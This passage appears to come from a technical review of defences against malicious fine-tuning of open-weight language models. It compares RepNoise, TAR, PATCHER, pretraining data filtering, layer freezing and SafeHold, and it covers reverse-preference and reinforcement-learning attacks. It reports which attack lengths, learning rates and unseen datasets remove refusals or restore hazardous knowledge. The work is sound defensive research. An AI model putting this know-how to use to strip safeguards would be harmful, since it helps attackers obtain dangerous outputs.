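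VAA on Qwen3 shows why the final score alone can mislead. At the highest rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, so an attacker would have done better to stop early. By the end, general ability had dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, about chance level. The attack mostly wrecked the model in this case, although VAA was meant to preserve refusals.

Only VAA on Zephyr held throughout, with harmfulness never exceeding 0.069 at any learning rate. But before any attack, its general ability was 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. Losing more than a third of the score would be hard to reconcile with the stability condition, and a weaker model may also score low on harmfulness because its answers are less useful. VAA did not hold on the other models, so VAA alone can't explain the result on Zephyr.

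Each run used a single seed, so individual figures could change if someone repeated the runs, but chance is much less likely to explain why all 72 moved in the same direction. The experiment used only one dataset, and it is better evidence about the effect of training length than about the effect of data quantity, because the attacker had seen all 9,000 examples by step 1,125 and only repeated them after that.

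### PATCHER's longer simulations

If a defence fails because its simulated attacks are too short, the developer could make them longer. This takes a lot of compute in TAR, which runs a new simulation for every update to the defence. PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, uses each simulation many times.

PATCHER alternates between two stages. In the first, it fully fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ, which the paper calls an attack vector. In the second, it returns to the model as it was and makes 1,000 updates that lower the loss

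αL_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L_safe(θ)

where L_safe is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests and α is 0.5. The first term trains the model to stay safe when somebody adds δ to its weights, and the second keeps it safe as released. PATCHER then simulates a new attack on the updated model, and repeats the cycle 15 times.

This takes 15 × 300 = 4,500 simulated attack steps for 15,000 updates. Running a new 300-step attack for every update would have taken 4.5 million. But a reused δ becomes out of date as the model changes, because an attack on the updated model would move the weights slightly differently.

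The paper offers a theoretical argument for long simulations. PATCHER, like TAR, updates the defence with an approximate gradient. For small learning rates and a smooth loss, the relative error in that gradient is at most about

η[M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)]

Here T_test is the number of steps in the real attack, T_train is the number in the simulated one, and η is the learning rate. M₋ and M₊ limit how fast the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and G limits the ratio of the gradients' sizes. The first term comes from ignoring, as TAR also does, how a different starting point would change the attacker's path. It grows with the length of the real attack no matter what the developer simulates. The second term shrinks as the simulation gets longer and disappears when the simulated and real attacks have the same number of steps.

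In practice, simulations of 50 steps gave little protection, and results improved quickly up to 300 steps. The researchers see this as support for the theory, but the formula can explain only a small part of the improvement. Against their standard attack of 2,000 steps, going from 50 to 300 simulated steps reduces T_test − T_train from 1,950 to 1,700, which lowers the bound by at most 13%, whatever the constants are. Most of the improvement probably has another cause, such as longer simulations changing the weights in ways that are more like a real attack. The gains levelled off beyond 300 steps, and the researchers suggest this is because the simulated and real attacks use different data and so diverge.

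PATCHER did well in the main tests. The table shows the success rate of the standard attack, which used full fine-tuning, averaged over the harmful requests from AdvBench, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI.

| Attack success (%) | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.1 | 88.1 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4 | 88.1 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8 | 73.9 | 46.0 |

The researchers built the refusal version of TAR themselves for the two Qwen models, so TAR's poor results may partly reflect their adaptation. For Llama they used a published TAR model because their own attempt ran out of memory. PATCHER's lead over ordinary training is fairly steady across the three models, but even in its best result, the attacker still gets a harmful answer to one request in five. On the smallest model, the lead fell from 30 points to 21 when the attacker's harmful examples came from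 a second collection, and to 9 when they came from a third.

PATCHER requires a moderate amount of training time and memory. For the smallest model, ordinary safety training took one hour and 35 gigabytes of memory, while PATCHER took two and a quarter hours and 44 gigabytes. TAR took slightly longer than PATCHER and used 71 gigabytes, even though its simulated attacks lasted only 64 steps. A version of PATCHER that runs both stages in parallel on separate processors took about an hour and a half but used 91 gigabytes in total.

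Developers could also strengthen the defence by replacing the attack vector more often, though this takes more compute. When the researchers replaced it every 500 updates instead of every 1,000, average attack success on the smallest model fell from 20.9% to 14.1%. Replacing it every 200 updates reduced attack success only slightly further, to 13.1%.

They then varied the number of training steps and the size of the attacker's dataset. With more steps on the same dataset, PATCHER's lead over ordinary training stayed about the same, but its protection gradually weakened as the dataset grew. The researchers suspect that larger datasets send training along more varied paths, which the stored attack vectors don't cover. It may also be that repeating a small dataset teaches the model little once it has learned the answers, which would make the extra steps a weak test.

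### Steps, examples and outside tests

Counting repeats, the attacker in the PATCHER experiment trained on 1,600 harmful examples over 2,000 steps, compared with 27,000 over 3,375 steps in the Zloczower experiment. Only a fifth of PATCHER's attack data was harmful. PATCHER was not among the six defences in the Zloczower experiment, so its resistance to an attack of that size is unknown.

The same ambiguity affects claims across the field. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Outside teams that attack the defences find resistance to around several hundred steps at best. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

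Some of this gap may come from the use of different units. If each step uses eight examples, 500 steps use 4,000 examples, so a claim of "thousands of examples" and a finding of "several hundred steps" could describe the same run. A claim of 20,000 examples would equal 2,500 steps, and several hundred would then be a real shortfall. The figures for TAR are easier to compare because both are in steps. After outside testing, its developers reduced their claim from thousands of steps to hundreds.

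The observation carries some weight because people who helped build these defences co-wrote the paper, including Frank Rudzicz, who worked on RepNoise, and Dan Hendrycks, who worked on TAR. The paper also expresses doubt that surviving thousands of steps would deter anyone, since an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Filtering the data before training

The defence described here that resisted fine-tuning the longest does not simulate an attacker. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the training text, then trained language models from scratch on what remained. The idea is that fine-tuning can quickly recover knowledge a model already has, but takes much longer to teach it something it never learned.

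Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a list of biological vocabulary. If it finds at least two, a small language model then classifies the document as hazardous or not. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document flagged by the first, about 8% of the main training text. The models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens.

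O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models using the collection of biology papers that accompanies WMDP. They trained for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, going through the collection twice. Two of the four runs used full fine-tuning and two used LoRA. They report that the filtered models resisted this much training, which is more than ten times what models protected by the best existing post-training methods could resist. The comparison left out TAR, which they considered expensive and delicate.

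Choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, well above chance. To measure knowledge more carefully, the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a second test, they scored each possible answer separately, so the model couldn't compare the options.

A further experiment supports the explanation that the knowledge was missing from the filtered models. Fine-tuning them on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not change their scores on hazardous biology. The same fine-tuning quickly undid the protection of models defended by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the activations on harmful text. TAR had failed a comparable test, in which training on permitted text restored much of the hidden knowledge.

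The published curves show only the average and spread of the four attacks, so it is hard to tell whether full fine-tuning or LoRA was more effective. As with random seeds, the most successful run would be more informative than the average. The models were also small and not very capable by current standards, so larger ones might relearn the material faster.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large number. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and anyone able to run the first few thousand steps could cheaply run a few thousand more. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, because producing the WMDP questions and text cost over $200,000. Their attack used a ready-made collection, and a malicious attacker might struggle to assemble a truly dangerous equivalent. Casper and colleagues are less sure that data would be much of an obstacle.

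A more basic weakness of filtering is that models can still use the missing facts when the prompt supplies them. The researchers wrote 1,000 biology questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper, and tested the models with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the summary was included. An attacker who has the right documents, or a search tool that finds them, may not need to fine-tune the model.

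Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using information in the prompt. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and supplied the relevant text, no combination of defences held. They point out that someone who can find such documents could read them unaided, so the model may not add much. That is less reassuring if the model can explain and combine material that its user can't understand.

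Filtering is also better suited to limiting what a model knows than what it is willing to do. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on data filtered for toxic content were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harm. A model doesn't need rare facts to write abuse or to stop refusing, so the 10,000 steps can't be compared directly with the 3,375 steps in the BeaverTails experiment. Filtering doesn't always work for knowledge either. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and suggest that success may depend on details of the filter.

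### Attacks with very few examples

Even when the attacker uses little data, a defence may stop an attack with five examples but fail against one with 25. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples, with three seeds for each number. Their main experiment froze part of the model during fine-tuning, which only a provider who controls the training can enforce. They did not test defences that a developer applies before release, but the study is still useful here because it varies the amount of data over a range that most studies skip.

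The researchers first looked for the layers the attack had damaged. They ran the original and attacked models on the same text and replaced the attacked model's activations at one layer with the original's. If refusals returned, the layers above could still produce a refusal from undamaged input. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, refusals began to return at around layer 15. The researchers then froze the first 18 layers and repeated the attack on the rest.

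With 100 harmful examples, freezing the layers did not preserve refusals in any of the six models. The original Llama model refused between 92% and 96% of harmful requests, and the attacked model refused at most 1% even with the layers frozen. Training had removed the refusals in a different way, and the point at which they could be recovered had moved up to layers 27 and 28.

The same defence worked with less data. On Llama, it kept refusals near their original level with ten examples but had failed by 25. Three other models also kept more of their refusals when trained on fewer examples, though the protection was only partial in two of them. The defence would therefore have looked strong in a test with ten examples and useless in one with 100.

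Tests with few examples also need an undefended model for comparison. Each model has a minimum number of examples the attack needs to remove refusals even without a defence, so an attack with five examples could fail because of the defence or because five examples are too few. Lee and colleagues also tested whether the location of the frozen layers mattered by freezing the same number of layers elsewhere in the model. This protected refusals less when the attack used few examples, which suggests that the location mattered and not just the number of weights left to train.

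At 100 examples, whether freezing the layers appears to help depends on the measure. Refusals had almost vanished, but Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, rated fewer answers unsafe when the layers were frozen. For one 13-billion-weight model, the unsafe share fell from 89–95% to 23–63%, depending on the seed. Many of the answers contained legal or ethical warnings instead of outright refusals. For Llama-3.1-8B, the unsafe share fell by only a few percentage points.

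The researchers also mixed harmful examples into ordinary training data. When 5% of the data was harmful, the frozen Llama model still refused between 74% and 92% of harmful requests and learned its intended task. When 15% was harmful, it refused only 8% to 14%. A provider could use this defence to protect customers whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but a deliberate attacker could overcome it by adding more.

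## Unseen datasets, kinds of harm and subject areas

An attacker also chooses what to train on, and a developer can rarely know in advance which harmful text that will be. The attacker's data can differ from the developer's by four increasing distances:

1. new examples from the same dataset
2. a kind of harm that the developer left out, taken from the same dataset
3. a new dataset on the same subject
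4. a new subject

The immunization conditions distinguish only between in-domain and cross-domain generalisation, so it is unclear whether a new dataset on the same subject counts as in-domain. Most people would place two collections of harmful questions in the same domain, but a defence may work against only one of them.

Some tests attack a defence with the same examples used to build it. Rosati and colleagues did this in their main experiments on RepNoise, and they describe it as the best case for a defender. The table shows which differences between the defence's data and the attacker's data the RepNoise and TAR teams tested separately.

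| Defence | New examples | New kind of harm | New dataset | New subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TAR, biology | No | No | 2 of 26 attacks | No |
| TAR, chemistry and computer security | No | No | No | No |
| TAR, refusals | No | No | All 5 attacks | No |

### Kinds of harm left out of RepNoise's training

BeaverTails sorts its harmful questions and answers into 14 kinds of harm. Rosati and colleagues withheld five of them (crime, privacy, toxic language, violence and sexually explicit material) while building RepNoise, then attacked the model with 1,000 examples of each withheld kind. In a separate test, they built the defence with 5,000 random BeaverTails examples and attacked it with 5,000 others. Harmfulness is again scored from 0 to 1.

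| Harmfulness after the attack | Lowest learning rate | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld kinds of harm, undefended | 0.40–0.53 | 0.75–0.81 | 0.74–0.80 |
| Withheld kinds of harm, RepNoise | 0.01–0.09 | 0.00–0.10 | 0.00–0.14 |
| New examples, undefended | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| New examples, RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

RepNoise did about as well against kinds of harm left out of its defence data as against familiar examples, where it scored between 0.08 and 0.11 after attacks with 1,000 examples. On this evidence, a developer could leave a kind of harm out of the defence data with almost no loss of protection.

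This evidence has three limitations. The paper does not make clear whether the researchers withheld the five kinds together or one at a time. Withholding one at a time would be an easier test, because the defence would have covered the other 13. The lowest scores may also reflect damage to the model. When the researchers tried a wider range of learning rates, every score of 0.00 came from a model that no longer wrote fluently. The main results all come from one random seed. With two other seeds, the strongest of three attacks raised RepNoise's harmfulness to 0.75 and 0.77.

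The amount of defence data also mattered. RepNoise built with 1,000 examples scored 0.28 after the weakest of six attacks and 0.73 after the strongest. With 2,500 examples, it scored between 0.10 and 0.12 after five of the attacks, but still 0.68 after the strongest. RepNoise therefore seems to need a good sample of the dataset, but not every example or topic in it.

### The same subject from another source

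RepNoise failed when the attack data came from HEx-PHI, the set of 330 harmful requests described earlier. HEx-PHI contains only requests, so Rosati and colleagues generated harmful answers with a Llama-2 model they had already trained on BeaverTails, and refusals with the original chat model. They checked both by hand, then attacked with 100 of these examples.

| Data used to build RepNoise | Attack data | Harmfulness after the attack |
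|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 100 BeaverTails examples | 0.06 |
| BeaverTails | 100 HEx-PHI examples | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails and the other 230 HEx-PHI examples | The same 100 HEx-PHI examples | 0.01 |

The jump from 0.06 to 0.74 may not show that the defence fails to transfer. The paper also reports an attempt to repeat the 100-example attack from 2023 with BeaverTails data, which barely affected the undefended model, raising its harmfulness from 0.04 to 0.06. If the two attacks were alike, as the paper suggests, a score of 0.06 is no evidence that RepNoise resisted anything. HEx-PHI may simply make a stronger attack, and the paper gives no score for an undefended model trained on it.

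The drop from 0.74 to 0.01 is better evidence, because the attack stayed the same and only the defence changed. It suggests RepNoise can resist fine-tuning on HEx-PHI data if the developer has some of that data to train the defence on. However, the researchers added the HEx-PHI examples at a learning rate 15 times that of the original defence and do not report how capable the resulting model was, so part of the improvement could come from heavier training or from damage to the model.

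Even with these doubts, an attack with 100 examples defeated a model that had withstood thousands from BeaverTails. The earlier success with withheld kinds of harm probably looked like generalisation because the examples still had a lot in common. BeaverTails drew its questions from one earlier collection of prompts, and a single model, Alpaca-7B, wrote the answers. Leaving out the questions on violence removes a topic, but the remaining data has the same phrasing, format and style of answer. RepNoise may block text that resembles BeaverTails, whatever its topic.

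The HEx-PHI test took its questions from a new source but kept much of the subject matter. Its answers came from a model trained on BeaverTails, so their style was probably familiar too. HEx-PHI also covers some harms that BeaverTails does not, such as malware, so the result could reflect either the new source or the new harms. An attack limited to the harms that both collections cover would separate these two explanations.

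An outside comparison also suggests RepNoise does poorly on new datasets. Tamirisa and colleagues attacked a RepNoise model with the 541 harmful exchanges they used against TAR's refusal version. Adversarial prompts succeeded 18.8% of the time before the attacks and 74.5% afterwards. They did not test an undefended version of the same Llama-2 model, so it is unclear how much protection RepNoise provided.

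A defence can lose only part of its protection on unseen datasets. PATCHER, for example, kept some of its lead over ordinary safety training when the attacker used other datasets. A developer who tests only on data from the original source would overestimate the protection, whether the loss is partial or complete.

### From harmful questions to toxic text

Rosati and colleagues also tested RepNoise across different tasks. They trained models to continue toxic snippets of text, using 351 examples from DecodingTrust. They built one RepNoise model with this data and another with BeaverTails, then attacked each model with both datasets. They scored each task with a different classifier, so the figures are comparable only between rows with the same attack data.

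| Attack data | Defence data | Lowest learning rate | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | None | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Toxic text | Toxic text | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Toxic text | BeaverTails | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| BeaverTails | None | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| BeaverTails | Toxic text | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

A defence built with BeaverTails gave almost no protection against toxic text. At the lowest learning rate, the defended model scored 0.63, which was worse than the undefended model's 0.40. A defence built with toxic text was more successful against BeaverTails attacks. It stopped the weakest attack and roughly halved the effect of the next, but did little against the strongest.

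The researchers used different settings for toxic text, including four passes through the data instead of one and a much larger weight on one of the loss terms. Those settings could have caused the difference, so it doesn't show that toxic text is better material for a defence.

They do not find the failure surprising, since neural networks often do badly on data unlike their training data. But it means a developer would have to collect examples from every domain an attacker might use, and RepNoise also needs a safe answer for every harmful one.

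### TAR against unseen data

Two of TAR's 26 test attacks trained on the set of biology papers that accompanies WMDP, which TAR's developers had not used to build the defence. Apart from their length, these two attacks matched the simulated attacks in every setting that Tamirisa and colleagues list, including optimiser, learning rates and batch size, so they are a fairly clean test of new data. O'Brien and colleagues later used the same kind of material to attack their filtered models.

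Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR withstood realistic attacks far better than earlier defences, including attacks with completely held-out data. TAR did better here than RepNoise did on HEx-PHI, plausibly because its simulated attacks already drew on two biology collections, so its developers had penalised resistance that worked for only one. But the evidence comes from only two attacks, both using the same new collection, and neither used the gentler learning-rate schedule that later defeated TAR on familiar data.

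The researchers had no suitable second dataset for the other two subjects. Their chemistry text came from a private collection. For computer security, they gathered about 18,000 write-ups of hacking contests from one website and used them both to build the defence and to attack it. TAR's low average accuracy in computer security after an attack therefore shows that it resists an attacker who trains on that website's write-ups. Textbooks or reports of software flaws may be as different from contest write-ups as HEx-PHI is from BeaverTails.

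The researchers tested TAR's refusal version only against unseen data, and it did only slightly better than ordinary refusal training. They ran no matching attack with the Anthropic data they had used to build the defence, so the weak result could be due to the new dataset, or TAR's refusal training could have been weak from the start.

The final scores also don't show how much fine-tuning changed each model. The TAR model was already more vulnerable to adversarial prompts before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then raised the prompts' success rate by 32.5 points against the TAR model and by 57.8 points against the ordinary one. But an attacker cares about the final success rate, which was only 8.6 points lower against the TAR model.

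### Permitted subjects should stay trainable

A defence against harmful requests should generalise widely, since developers want a model to resist more than the requests in one dataset. A defence that restricts knowledge should generalise more narrowly. One built to block hazardous biology, for example, has generalised too far if it also prevents the model from learning economics.

Tamirisa and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning two TAR models on economics text.

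| Accuracy (%) | Economics before | Economics after | Restricted subject before | Restricted subject after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR for biology | 59.7 | 64.7 | 28.1 | 30.1 |
| TAR for chemistry | 58.6 | 62.8 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

Both models learned some economics and relearned very little of the restricted subject. A gain of 5.0 points is encouraging, but the researchers do not report how much an undefended model would have gained from the same training. They also used the lowest learning rate in their experiments, a tenth of the lower rate they usually used in attacks. TAR seems to make the start of training unstable at higher rates, so an honest user with more ordinary settings might find the model harder to train.

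The evidence for RepNoise is better on this point because Rosati and colleagues did include an undefended model. They fine-tuned the defended and undefended models on five tasks that turn text into structured data, such as extracting a restaurant's name and price range from a description. They then scored each model on how much the words in its output overlapped with a reference answer. The two models' scores were within 0.01 of each other on every task.

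Harmless training may still weaken the defence. After each of the five tasks, the researchers attacked the models with 1,000 BeaverTails examples. Without prior harmless training, the same attack had given the RepNoise model a harmfulness score of 0.08. Its score was between 0.00 and 0.08 after four of the tasks, but 0.27 after training on Dutch and English news. The undefended model scored between 0.55 and 0.75 across the five tasks, so most of the protection remained.

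The researchers also trained a RepNoise-defended model on Alpaca, a public set of harmless instructions and answers, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of its responses to harmful requests from 1 to 5. The average rose from 1.16 to 2.13, compared with a rise from 1.02 to 1.68 for the undefended model. They count this as successful mitigation because 2.13 is still fairly low, but the defended model ended up more harmful than the undefended one after training that many honest users might do.

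### Drawing a line inside biology

Economics is an easy subject to keep trainable because it has so little to do with biology. Subjects closer to biology are harder because a training step on one kind of text also changes the loss on another, unless their gradients are at right angles. SEAM exploits this effect. The gradients of unrelated subjects should be nearly at right angles, so learning one hardly affects the other. Two branches of biology share vocabulary, facts and ways of reasoning, so their gradients will often point in partly the same direction, and learning one will then lower the loss on the other. A developer who wants a model to be able to learn one branch but not the other needs training on the permitted text to teach only what is specific to that branch.

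The developer also has to decide which text is restricted. For TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues had a language model sort 49,984 biology passages by whether they belonged to "Cellular Biology". The 7,558 passages it put in that category, about 15%, became restricted text, and the rest became permitted text. Because the passages were sorted by topic and not by danger, a school lesson on cell division might count as restricted, while an account of how a disease spreads between animals might count as permitted.

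This shortcut is defensible in research because WMDP is itself only a proxy for hazardous knowledge, so the experiment needs only a plausible stand-in. For a released model, the choice of boundary would affect who can use it and what an attacker can recover. Both problems appeared in the outside tests, where permitted biology text restored most of the restricted knowledge and the second TAR model answered a basic microbiology question with gibberish.

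The usual ability score would not have detected the damage to ordinary biology, because Tamirisa and colleagues left biology-related subjects out of MMLU when they measured what TAR had preserved. This is reasonable for checking unrelated abilities, since a defence may have to remove some related knowledge, but a developer could remove far more biology than necessary without lowering the score. A fuller test would include several subjects progressively less related to the restricted one, such as medicine, plant biology and economics, and measure both how well the model answers questions on each and how well it can still learn it.

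### Image models confined to one domain

Researchers working on image models had an earlier, mainly commercial reason to confine a model to some domains. A company that sells a model for one purpose may want to stop customers from using it for another. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence*, divide intellectual property protection into reactive methods, which help an owner prove theft afterwards, and proactive methods, which try to prevent misuse. They note that most earlier surveys covered attacks on reactive methods but ignored attacks on proactive ones.

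Non-transferable learning, a proactive method from 2021, trains a model to be accurate in an authorised domain and inaccurate elsewhere. It does this by making the model's features (internal activations) differ more between images inside and outside that domain. *Model Barrier* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea into a method called CUTI-domain, short for "compact un-transferable isolation domain".

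The domains in these experiments differ mostly in appearance. Four datasets show the digits from 0 to 9 in different handwriting, colours or backgrounds. The method separates an image's content, such as which digit it shows, from its style, such as texture and brightness. It represents style by the mean μ and variance σ of the features in each channel of a layer.

The method then creates an artificial domain between the authorised and forbidden ones. It gives the features f of a forbidden image some of the authorised style:

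f′ = f × c₁(σ) + c₂(μ)

Here μ and σ come from authorised images, and c₁ and c₂ are small learned layers. Training lowers the error on authorised images throughout. In alternate passes through the data, it also raises the error on the artificial domain or on the forbidden one. The artificial domain is meant to teach the model to fail even on images that look fairly similar to authorised ones.

This version requires examples of the forbidden domain. When the developer has none, a second version generates substitutes. One network produces new images, and another method repaints existing images in random styles.

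| Average change in accuracy (percentage points) | Forbidden domain known | Forbidden domain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| On forbidden digits | −55.9 | −53.5 |
| On authorised digits | −0.1 | −1.0 |

Protection was only 2.4 points weaker when the forbidden domain was unknown. Whether or not it was known, the accuracy of a model trained on one set of handwritten digits fell from 98.0% to 6.7% on another set, which is worse than guessing.

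This transfer is much better than RepNoise achieved with HEx-PHI, but the task was easier. The hidden datasets contained the same ten digits and differed mainly in style, so random styles could cover many of the differences. Developers have no comparably simple way to generate all the forms harmful text might take.

The comparison also suggests why RepNoise got the results it did. Wang and colleagues deliberately tied a model's abilities to the style of one dataset, and RepNoise's protection may have become tied to the style of BeaverTails by accident. If so, the tendency of neural networks to rely on style, which is useful to the owner of an image model, is a problem for the developer of a language-model defence.

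A larger difference is that the CUTI-domain tests mostly measured whether the released model worked on forbidden images, not whether someone could retrain it to do so, although the paper warns that thieves can adapt a model to a new domain. The test closest to retraining treated images with a small added patch, or watermark, as the forbidden domain. The researchers then applied five methods for removing watermarks, including further training of the model, and accuracy on the patched images stayed between 8% and 26%. That shows some resistance to changes in the weights, but it does not directly test the obvious attack, training the model on correctly labelled forbidden images.

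SOPHON, which Deng and others proposed in 2024, tries to prevent an attacker from fine-tuning a model for a restricted domain. Tamirisa and colleagues describe it as an extension of the meta-learning approach in *Self-Destructing Models* to small image classifiers and image generators. Like TAR, it therefore prepares a model by simulating further training. Tamirisa and colleagues had to modify SOPHON substantially before they could try it on a large language model, so its results on images may not hold for text.

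Later experiments on language models make the problem look harder. An undefended language model usually already has the knowledge or behaviour that the developer wants to block, so the defence must prevent recovery as well as new learning. RepNoise resisted recovery with data from a known source but failed with data from a new source on nearly the same subject. None of its results shows the close match between known and unknown domains found in the image experiments.

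### A defence for code generation

Training data on one subject can also remove refusals on another. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model for writing software, on three harmful datasets of 300 examples each, two about computer security and one general. All three weakened the model's refusals of malicious-code requests, but the general dataset weakened them most on every test. After training on the general dataset, the model complied with between 91.6% and 98.5% of the requests across the tests.

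A developer who wants to stop a model from writing malicious code therefore cannot prepare only for attacks that train on code. It matters how much the attack data differs from the defence data, and also how closely the attack data relates to the harm that results.

Tian and colleagues propose a defence called SafeHold, which works while a provider fine-tunes the model for a customer. The provider chooses eight general harmful requests beforehand and writes one standard refusal. Every update to the model then lowers the sum

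L_user + 0.6 L_anchor + L_refusal

where L_user is the loss on the customer's data. L_anchor measures how far the model's probabilities for the first token of its response to the eight requests have moved from those of the original model. L_refusal is the loss on the whole standard refusal. Including the whole refusal matters because a model can start to refuse and then comply anyway. When the researchers trained on only the first word of the refusal along with L_anchor, harmful compliance averaged 61.7%, compared with 23.1% for the full method.

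They tested SafeHold on five models by fine-tuning each on the general harmful dataset and then making malicious-code requests from three collections. Average compliance was as follows:

| | Compliance with malicious-code requests (%) |
|---|---|
| Original models, before fine-tuning | 52.0 |
| Fine-tuned without a defence | 95.1 |
| Vaccine | 93.9 |
| LiSA, the best of five earlier defences | 47.4 |
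| SafeHold | 23.1 |

SafeHold left the models safer on average than they were before the attack, partly because they were not very safe to begin with. Rosati and colleagues met a similar problem when they considered testing RepNoise on malicious code. Their starting models did not refuse requests for it, so there was no safeguard to preserve.

The result is good evidence that refusals can transfer from one subject to another. The eight requests came from a general collection, separate from the attack data and the test requests, yet they protected against malicious code. But protection varied between models, with average compliance of 10.2% for Llama-3.2-3B and 39.2% for Mistral-7B.

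There is less evidence on unfamiliar attack data. Tian and colleagues used only the general dataset to attack the defended models. They also had two harmful datasets about computer security, but trained only undefended models on them. SafeHold might work just as well against those two datasets, particularly since they did less damage to the undefended model, but the experiment does not show this. Tian and colleagues list more varied training data as future work.

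SafeHold also offers no protection once someone has the weights. Compliance fell with more training, from 36.3% after one pass through the harmful data to 23.1% after two, because every update also trained the model on the refusals. An attacker training a downloaded copy would minimise L_user alone, which leaves the refusals out.

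## Reinforcement learning and preference training

The attacks on language models described so far used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy chosen text, and most defences are designed to resist it. TAR, Booster and PATCHER all simulate this kind of attack, although TAR's refusal version used a preference loss to score the attacked model. Attackers can also train a model by comparing or scoring its answers, as developers do. OpenAI, for example, used reinforcement learning when it looked for the most harm its open-weight model could do.

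### What each kind of training needs and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning needs an answer for every prompt and trains the model to make those answers more likely. An attacker therefore has to find or write harmful answers, and the model learns their style and mistakes along with their content.

Preference training needs two answers to each prompt, a⁺ and a⁻, and a label for which is better. A common method, direct preference optimisation, assumes that each answer has a hidden score R. As *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) sets out, the probability that a⁺ beats a⁻ is then σ(R(a⁺) − R(a⁻)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The method takes the score from the model itself:

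R(a) = β log [p(a | u; θ) / p(a | u; θ₀)]

Here θ₀ stands for the starting weights and β is a constant. The loss is −log σ(R(a⁺) − R(a⁻)), and its gradient is a positive multiple of

∇log p(a⁻ | u; θ) − ∇log p(a⁺ | u; θ)

Since training moves against the gradient, each update pushes towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one.

In safety training, the preferred answer to a harmful request is usually a refusal. A reverse preference attack swaps the labels so that the harmful answer is preferred. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence for datasets in which an attacker has swapped a limited number of labels. The defence needs an upper limit on that number, and the defender has to run the training. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who has the model's weights, since they can swap every label and run the training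 themselves.

Reinforcement learning needs only prompts and a reward function, which scores whatever the model writes. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes G answers to a prompt and each answer aᵢ gets a reward rᵢ. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, describe the loss, in simplified form, as the supervised loss on each answer multiplied by a weight Aᵢ, called its advantage:

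−(1/G) Σ Aᵢ log p(aᵢ | u; θ), with Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards)

Suppose the model refuses a harmful request three times and complies once, and the attacker's reward is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. The compliant answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each refusal gets −0.58, so the update makes compliance more likely. If all four answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

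The resulting gradients can differ a lot from those a defence was built to resist. Preference training and reinforcement learning directly push the model away from refusals, which an ordinary supervised attack never trains on. In reinforcement learning, the model also writes the harmful answers itself, and they change during training. RepNoise scrambles activations on a fixed collection of harmful answers, and SEAM ties the loss of ability to the gradient on such a collection, so neither necessarily covers the answers the model generates. Many reinforcement learning methods also penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour, which helps preserve the abilities that a self-destruction defence is meant to ruin.

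Still, all three kinds of training make compliance more likely, so their gradients could overlap enough for a defence to transfer.

### Attacks on undefended models

*Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO as attacks on three models that had only ordinary safety training. Both attacks used harmful requests from BeaverTails and took roughly the same computing time. The researchers then tested each model on the StrongREJECT requests, but they measured the share of answers that a classifier from the BeaverTails project labelled unsafe, so the figures are not StrongREJECT scores.

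| | Before the attack | Supervised, three learning rates | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers (%), Qwen2.5-3B | 9.3 | 32.9–65.2 | 72.5 |
| Unsafe answers (%), Qwen2.5-7B | 5.8 | 30.0–68.1 | 78.6 |
| Unsafe answers (%), Ministral-8B | 20.1 | 64.9–70.9 | 83.7 |
| School mathematics (%), Qwen2.5-3B | 81.0 | 36.4–74.8 | 78.8 |
| School mathematics (%), Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4 | 33.2–87.6 | 89.2 |
| School mathematics (%), Ministral-8B | 73.0 | 43.2–74.2 | 75.0 |

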